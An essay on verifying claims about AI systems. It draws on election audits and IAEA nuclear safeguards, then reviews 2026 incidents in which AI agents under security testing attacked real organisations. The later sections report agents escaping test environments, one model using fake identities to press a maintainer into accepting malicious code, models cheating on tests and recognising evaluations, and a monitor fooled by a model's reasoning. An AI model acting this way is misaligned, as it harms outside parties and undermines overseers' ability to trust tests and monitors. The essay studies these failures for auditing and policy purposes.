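Appel and colleagues would give a pen and a paper ballot to everyone who can use them. The proposal seems right, even though ballot-marking devices have advantages, especially for disabled voters and in elections with several languages, and people make mistakes when they mark ballots by hand. It keeps the devices for people who need them and greatly reduces the number of votes that a faulty one could change.

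### Which claims about AI leave a paper trail

Auditors can check a claim about an AI system this way only if they can compare its results with evidence that doesn't come from the system. Suppose a government agency uses a model to decide 100,000 applications for disability benefits, and claims that at least 95% of the decisions are correct. Auditors could draw a random sample and have experienced caseworkers decide those applications again from the original files, without seeing the model's answers. If the sample did not strongly support the claim, caseworkers would review the rest of the applications too.

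For this kind of claim, the auditors would not need the model's weights, its training data or the developer's cooperation, whereas most designs for AI auditing depend on access to the model.

The conditions are similar to those for ballots. The agency has to secure the files before anyone knows which ones the auditors will pick, or its staff could alter those files first, as KPMG did with the audits it knew inspectors would examine. The files also have to be original. If a model interviewed the applicants and wrote the notes, its notes are like a printout that the voter never read, and caseworkers who rely on them may repeat its mistakes. Deciding on benefits also takes more judgement than reading a ballot, so the agency would need to decide in advance what counts as an error and measure how often two caseworkers disagree.

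A claim that a model will never pursue a harmful aim cannot be audited like an election result. It concerns situations that have not happened yet, so auditors have nothing to sample at random and no full count to fall back on. A model could have such an aim for months without acting on it, leaving no trace outside the model. Its written reasoning might reveal the aim, but the model produces that record itself. If the model can recognise a test, it could also influence the results.

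Developers can still make narrower claims that qualify. A company might state that in November its AI agents connected to no outside computers except those on an approved list. Auditors could check this against the records of a separate network provider, as long as the agents could not alter those records or reach the internet by another route.

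## Nuclear safeguards and proposals for an international AI inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether governments are diverting uranium or plutonium from civil uses to make bombs. Auditors can count nuclear material and compare it with the records, as they can with ballots, but a government, unlike a county election office, can expel the auditors.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections, known as safeguards. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. Its member governments fund it jointly, so inspectors' income doesn't depend on the country they are inspecting. That country can still reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones.

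### How inspectors account for nuclear material

1. The government declares its nuclear sites, their design and the material they hold.
2. The operator records everything that enters, leaves or changes form.
3. Inspectors compare these records with what they find. They count items, measure some of them and take samples.
4. They leave seals that show tampering, and cameras that keep watch between visits.
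5. At the end of each accounting period, they calculate how much material should be there and compare it with what they measured.

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg, it should have 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, the missing 3 kg may have been stolen, or the measurements may be wrong.

To decide how large a gap matters, the agency uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary also estimates how long a government with everything else ready would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts:

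| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the time available for detection should roughly match these estimates. In practice, the two match only loosely. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so a government that took some the day after an inspection could have the bomb parts ready before the next one.

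Inspectors rarely measure every item. If an operator has replaced ten of 100 containers with dummies, measuring seven at random gives a 53% chance of finding at least one dummy, and three such inspections raise the chance to about 90%. The glossary also warns that a government may borrow material from another site while inspectors are visiting. Inspecting both sites on the same day would expose this.

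The significant quantity is partly a political choice. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money. Measurement is also hard at large plants. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

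### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted safeguards, and inspectors visited its declared sites every year. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspection teams uncovered a large secret weapons programme that had gone "virtually undetected" during these visits, in the words of the Congressional Research Service (2017). Hirsch (2004) writes that the programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors knew well.

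The inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, not whether it was complete. They had some legal authority to look further but in practice kept to the declared sites. An AI auditor who examines only a company's best-known model makes a similar mistake.

Inspectors gained access to the other buildings only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms gave them what one inspector, in an interview published by the American laboratory PNNL, calls "dream conditions for verification". Even then, Iraqi authorities denied a team access to sites in June 1991, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1992).

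### Looking for what nobody declared

In 1997 the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to sign. A country that signs must declare more, including research and the manufacture of certain equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors can also ask to visit places outside the declared sites with at least 24 hours' notice. For some visits to buildings at declared sites, the minimum is two hours.

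In a day, an operator can move some equipment but often can't clean a building thoroughly. Enriching uranium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls and floors. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the particles' enrichment. If the operator has declared only reactor fuel at 4% and the particles are at 60%, the operator has to explain the discrepancy.

The former IAEA official Dillon notes that these powers are still considerably weaker than those inspectors had in Iraq. They are also voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that a proposed US-Saudi agreement allows visits at two hours' notice, but only to declared sites. This would leave open the gap that Iraq used.

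The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) states a weaker conclusion where it has weaker evidence. In 2024, 137 countries had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it concluded only that declared material did, according to *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, Energy Jobline's reprint of the agency's announcement. AI auditors could usefully copy this practice of limiting conclusions to what the evidence supports.

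### When inspectors cannot get in

Iran signed the protocol in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for a time (IAEA, 2025), but never ratified it. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

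Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of this material. Seals and cameras help only if their record is unbroken, so inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium again. By November they had not returned to the bombed sites, and their only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station (Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

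Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the United States is threatening to attack. It also worries that what inspectors learn will leak, after the US government offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). These concerns are understandable for a country that was bombed in 2025 and again in 2026, but they leave the UN nuclear agency unable to account for Iran's uranium.

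The International Atomic Energy Agency can only report noncompliance. Its 35-country board can refer a case to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. A U.S. government statement (2025) described earlier UN resolutions against Iran as back in effect, though Russia and China disputed this. Inspectors were still waiting for access a year later.

Inspectors detected North Korea's violations, but enforcement failed. In 1992 the country said it had separated a little plutonium once, but chemical analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. It expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The IAEA now relies mainly on satellite images, which showed a new extension to an enrichment plant going up within weeks this autumn (AsiaOne's *IAEA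 says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026)).

### Calls for an AI version

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. They wanted an authority that could inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers use their systems.

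In September 2026, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed the Security Council, where Altman called for international cooperation. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) describes the United States and China as divided over whether AI needs global rules.

Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance, and convene governments when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign the request. An inspectorate that covered only the signatories would miss the companies that train most of the leading models.

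### Counting chips

An AI inspectorate would need something to count, and in most proposals that is specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips, which few companies can make. A large data centre is also hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

The time a developer needs for a training run depends on how many chips it has. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, then takes about 2.9 million chip-days:

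- 10,000 chips need 290 days.
- 100,000 chips need 29 days.
- A million chips need about three days.

These times play the same role as the conversion times for uranium. Monthly visits might catch the first developer but would not catch the third, so inspectors would need instruments that monitor the chips continuously.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a report co-written by Miles Brundage, finds that governments could eventually use six largely independent methods to verify compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. The devices can show what known chips are doing, but it would take something else, such as a report from an employee, to reveal a secret data centre where none are installed.

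Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies have already sold. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in South Africa, which dismantled its bombs before it accepted full inspections in 1991. They studied its enrichment plants' old operating records to judge whether it had declared all its uranium. That took a good deal of cooperation, which an AI inspectorate could not count on.

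### Checking a training run without taking the model

A developer would not want foreign inspectors to copy its model or learn how it trained it. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a training run while keeping these secret. A simplified version works like this:

1. While training a model, each chip occasionally stores a hash of the weights it is working on. The developer cannot change the hash later.
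2. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their hashes.
3. The developer loads its training data, code and saved versions of the model into a data centre that both sides trust. Nobody can take this information out.
4. Computers there repeat a few short stretches of the training, chosen at random. They check that each stretch leads from one saved version to the next and that the versions match the hashes.

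If a developer secretly used 5% of its declared chips for a banned run, a random sample of 60 chips would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The sample would hardly need to grow if the developer had a million chips instead of 100,000. But it would need to be about ten times larger if the banned run used only 0.5% of the chips.

A successful check would show that the declared chips had trained the declared model, with the declared data and amount of computing. Inspectors could learn this without seeing the model's weights, but they would still have to test the model to find out whether it was safe.

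Electricity use may offer a simpler check. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) cites early results suggesting that patterns of power use can help distinguish AI training from other computing. This would help against a careless developer, but a determined one could run extra calculations to disguise the pattern. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the core difficulties the task of classifying what chips are doing when their owner is trying to deceive inspectors.

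The two 2025 reports appear to disagree about how ready verification is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that verifying many agreements is likely to be feasible, even if governments need to do it very soon, given substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries involved. The report Brundage co-wrote concludes that governments cannot verify compliance confidently without significant research progress.

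The two reports may be closer than they seem, because the second is about *confidential* oversight. Governments in a hurry could send inspectors into data centres and disconnect banned equipment. Most of the research is needed to do this without exposing commercial or military secrets. Brundage and colleagues' "treaty-grade" level 4 audits depend on similar technology.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

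Unlike stealing plutonium, copying an AI model leaves nothing missing, and every seal stays intact. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026)).

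Supporters of an inspectorate can answer that a stolen model still needs chips. Running a million copies takes a large data centre, which inspectors could monitor. This is a good answer for dangers that require many copies, but a poor one if a single copy could help someone make a virus.

Better algorithms cause a different problem, since they reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. If that amount halved every year, a model that took 10,000 chips 290 days to train could be trained in the same time with 1,250 chips three years later. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, these would draw less than two megawatts, which is not unusual for an industrial building. The inspectorate could lower its threshold each year, but it would then have to inspect a growing number of ordinary businesses. Inspections might give governments several years of control, which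 could be very valuable, but they would not provide permanent control.

The same chips can train a medical model or one that is good at cyberattacks. Nuclear technology has this problem too, because an enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. But inspectors can physically measure how enriched uranium is. The Russian fuel now used at Bushehr is enriched to 4.5%, and weapons-grade uranium to about 90%. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for a model's weights, so they would have to run tests that the developer or the model might anticipate.

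There is also no agreed dangerous quantity of AI. Supporters can fairly reply that the significant quantity is itself a convention and has still been useful for decades. But experts who dispute the plutonium figure differ by a factor of two, and the physics behind it does not change, whereas a computing threshold could be wrong by a factor of ten within a few years. The 21 countries' statement refers instead to capability thresholds, which are closer to what matters but much harder to measure.

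Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This seems right for large companies that accept the rules, because inspectors can check their chips, training records and release decisions without controlling every copy of every model. Such constraints do not help much with a government that refuses to take part.

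The biggest political difference is who would be inspected. The IAEA inspects mainly countries without nuclear weapons, while the five weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept only voluntary, limited checks. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the most powerful countries, above all the United States and China, which both have a veto in the UN Security Council.

A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles. Each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left the gates. They accepted this without trusting each other because the inspections were mutual. Checking the gates was useful because missiles are large and have to leave through them, whereas AI models can be copied electronically.

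### The network of AI institutes

The nearest thing to an international body of AI inspectors is a network of government testing institutes. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in November 2024, without China. Members have tested models together and compared their methods, which helps show whether two laboratories get the same result. The network gives its members no right to enter a company or a data centre.

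Australia's institute is a fairly typical newcomer. The Lowy Institute describes it as an advisory body with $29.9 million over four years and no AI-specific law behind it. In a voluntary agreement with the Australian government, Anthropic has promised to take part in joint safety evaluations with the institute and its American, British and Japanese counterparts. The institute has no explicit mandate to verify treaties.

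The Lowy Institute wants Australia to develop the ability to inspect AI systems. A country without frontier developers has no domestic developer to favour and less use for a rival's secrets. The institute concedes that Beijing would probably not see an American ally as neutral, but thinks Australia could still contribute to a multilateral body. Countries without frontier developers tend to have few people who have worked on frontier models, so they would need to train inspectors well before any treaty took effect.

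## AI safety tests that went wrong in 2026, and what no test can show

In July 2026 one member of that network, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that AI agents it was testing had spent several days acting against real people on the internet. Within about two months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents in their own tests.

### Tests that reached real targets

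AISI tested how well seven models could attack computer networks. It gave each agent a practice network with a hidden piece of data to retrieve, and ran the exercise 122 times. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models at their most capable. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

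In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But agents also misbehaved when they could have completed the task legitimately. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe.

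Anthropic's own incidents happened in test environments built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three the company found. In one, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers.

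| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | AISI | Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular |
| Internet access | On deliberately | On by mistake |
| Missing safeguards | Tight limits on internet access; monitoring of the tests as they ran | A check that the environment was sealed; monitoring of the tests as they ran |
| Who noticed | AISI's security team, from unusual network traffic | Anthropic, in a later review of its records |
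| From incident to public disclosure | About ten days | Three to four months for the earliest of the first three; seven to eight months for the fourth |

AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of the alert. Anthropic looked through its records only because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first disclosure had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

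Meta then disclosed that a testing error had given one of its models internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

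Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes, but that in each case nobody was monitoring the agents. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to saying the agents had "gone rogue", because people had asked them to hack. Her objection to the phrase is fair, but nobody had asked the agents to hack outsiders.

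### Would an outside audit have caught them?

Outsiders were already involved. AISI is an outside checker of AI companies, and Irregular was Anthropic's external partner. An auditor could probably have found Anthropic's problem in minutes by trying to load a public website from inside the test environment, but one who only read the documents would have found the same false statement that the models received.

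AISI's case is harder because an auditor checking compliance might well have passed its test setup. Open internet access was AISI's standard practice for these tests, and AISI says it was common elsewhere. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. To catch this, an auditor would have had to ask whether the practice was still adequate.

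Preparing for an outside review helped uncover one incident. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a break-in from January. Its staff found the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

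METR has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to records and staff. AISI is also sharing its records with METR.

Anthropic's revised explanation of its incidents shows why an independent investigation is useful. In July the company described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account after finding that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. The company also admitted relying too much on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself within six weeks, but the first explanation was more convenient for a company that sells the model, and Anthropic would not have withdrawn it without further investigation.

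### What a clean result establishes

Suppose a tester runs *n* independent tests of a model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident, in the usual statistical sense, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this rule in a 1983 paper, which Kaur (2026) builds on in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The rule is a good approximation even for small samples. For 20 clean tests it gives a limit of 15%, and *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives the exact limit as 13.9%.

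A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure might still fail once in 1,000 uses. At a million uses a day, that could mean 1,000 failures a day. To bring that upper limit down to one failure a day, the tester would need three million tests without a failure.

Kaur also works out how much a clean result should change someone's mind. For example, someone might test a model on 520 harmful requests, the size of a well-known public benchmark, after judging it equally likely that the model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result cuts the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts that chance only to 44%. The same benchmark can therefore be quite informative about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones.

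This kind of testing cannot rule out very rare failures. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, makes this argument with airliners among its examples. The target for the most critical aircraft software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The paper also shows that if a system has run for some time without failing, and there is no other evidence about it, it has only about an even chance of running equally long again. After ten years of flawless testing, the chance of a failure in the next ten would still be roughly 50%. Other evidence can improve those odds, but most of the confidence then has to come from that evidence, even after as much testing as is feasible.

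### Why 3,000 tests may be worth much less

These calculations assume that the tests are independent of each other and sampled from the ways people will use the system, but tests of an AI model usually meet neither condition.

Test results are not independent, because test questions resemble each other. If a tester writes 30 scenarios and has software produce 100 versions of each, and the model treats all versions of a scenario alike, the 3,000 tests provide about as much evidence as 30. The upper limit they can place on the failure rate is then 10% instead of 0.1%. The problem could be worse if the model recognises that it is being tested, because a single decision to behave well would determine every result.

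The requests used in safety tests are not typical of real use, because users do things that testers have not thought of and some deliberately search for a request that gets past the safeguards. A model also gives different answers to the same request. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found estimated failure rates near zero when testers tried each prompt only a few times, and higher rates when they repeated it more. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks as the system's configuration changes.

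### Whether the test measures the right thing

Even an enormous number of tests tells people little if they measure something else. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic and AISI each built simulated hacking exercises that tempted models to attack outsiders. In both, Mythos 5 did so far more often than Opus 4.8:

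| Model | Anthropic: runs with at least one severely harmful action | AISI: runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

AISI's figures come from *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Mythos 5 did worst in both exercises, but they produced very different rates of misbehaviour for the newer models. This is partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action, such as faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misbehaviour. Both sets of figures may be correct, but under a law that required a failure rate below 5%, Opus 5 would pass on one exercise and fail on the other.

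Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them with some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on Anthropic's earlier alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation the company had seen before. The tests were too imprecise to distinguish the two versions, which made it easy to choose the one employees found more pleasant to use. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

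Asking a model what it would do is a particularly poor guide to what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone, which would have earned it a good mark on an ethics questionnaire. Its behaviour did not change, and with all 16 pieces of evidence in place it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in three runs out of 25.

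Tests of skill can also mislead. In an analysis by AISI, every model sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests. A model that finds the answer without solving the problem gets credit for a skill it may not have.

Three other problems limit what testing can establish. Models increasingly recognise tests, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether newer Anthropic models had lower rates because they were better aligned or because they were better at recognising tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, says the reasoning that models write out is becoming less informative about such questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant faults that no efficient test of its answers will find.

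Making tests safer can make them less realistic. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes AISI's pre-release test of OpenAI's model, which was fully simulated so that the model could not touch a real system. The model attacked outsiders more often than its predecessors did, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could get hurt. That would be weak reassurance, since Mythos 5 gave the same justification when its targets were real.

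### Evidence that more tests cannot supply

One reply is that testers should use better methods instead of more questions. Kaur gives the example of a skilled attack campaign that would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A model would have to pass about 4,400 ordinary test questions in a row to provide the same evidence, if unsafe models failed 0.1% of them and safe models 0.05%. But the calculation for the campaign requires knowing the 90% and 10% rates. Testers could estimate them by trying the method on models with known faults, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

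Deeper access helps for the same reason. Anthropic used two methods that a tester with only black-box access could not have used. It restarted the models from chosen moments in the incidents, changed the evidence they saw and observed what they did next, which helped overturn its own July explanation. It also examined activity inside the models and found weak signs that Mythos 5's statements did not always match its internal state.

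Another reply is to keep monitoring the system after release. The observations would be representative because they come from real use, and a million uses a day would supply three million of them in three days. If a monitor could detect every failure and detected none in that time, the failure rate would probably be below one in a million. If it could detect only a tenth of failures, the upper limit on the rate would be ten times higher. Monitors can perform much worse than this in a real incident. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reviews records after the event, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the company's own incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, the rate rose to about 50%.

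Anthropic's newer monitors, which can halt a run in progress, reliably caught the behaviour from these incidents. That is encouraging but not very surprising, since the company built them after the incidents. Monitoring that only records failures is better suited to harms a company can remedy afterwards, such as by refunding customers who got bad advice from its chatbot, than to catastrophes, which it cannot undo.

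The most ambitious reply is the *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain have to write them. The author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For a hacking test, the main claim might be that the agent will not harm outsiders, and it could rest on three others:

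1. The agent cannot reach the internet.
2. A monitor will stop the agent if it tries to attack an outsider.
3. The agent will not try.

If each claim had a one in 100 chance of being false, and the chances were independent, the chance of all three being false would be one in a million. No amount of ordinary testing could establish a figure that low directly. But the claims may not be independent. If the reasoning that leads an agent to attack also persuades the monitor to let it continue, the second claim adds almost no assurance, and the figure is closer to one in 10,000.

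Writing the argument down would have helped in 2026, because Anthropic was relying on the first claim, and anyone who had to supply evidence for it would probably have tested the connection. In 2025, METR reviewed a similar kind of argument, Anthropic's sabotage report, and found an error by asking the company to confirm its assumptions one at a time.

A safety case can also be used to justify a decision people have already made. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a British inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the safety case for an air force patrol aircraft that had caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had left many hazards unresolved, and the people involved had generally assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser had failed to do its job properly. Developers who write safety cases for AI will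 have similar reasons to be optimistic, so somebody needs to look for the weakest claim.

### Auditors on keeping pace

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. People in the field whom Krywko interviewed for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* were not very impressed by the proposal.

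Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who reports having audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. But auditors with a desk in the building may become friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The auditors who talk most to staff, as Chiodo recommends, are also the most likely to grow fond of them. Moving auditors between companies every year or two, as accounting firms rotate their lead partners, might help a little.

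Anthropic would keep the right to remove sensitive material from the published findings, but could not remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects commercial and political interests to shape what Anthropic removes anyway.

The auditors also disagree about method. Chiodo wants to sample how a model behaves when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use will not reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, and the 3/*n* rule explains part of the disagreement. Samples of real use are good for measuring failures that are already fairly common, but to find a rare failure early, someone has to guess where it might occur and look there.

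Steinhardt's group found in August that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but it matters for audits because an auditor who works inside the company might get more cautious answers too. Steinhardt said the field does not really know how to solve this.

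Staffing may be the most immediate limit. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors cannot audit work that none of them understands. Few organisations outside the leading developers could assemble such a team, and the developers are trying to hire most of the same people.
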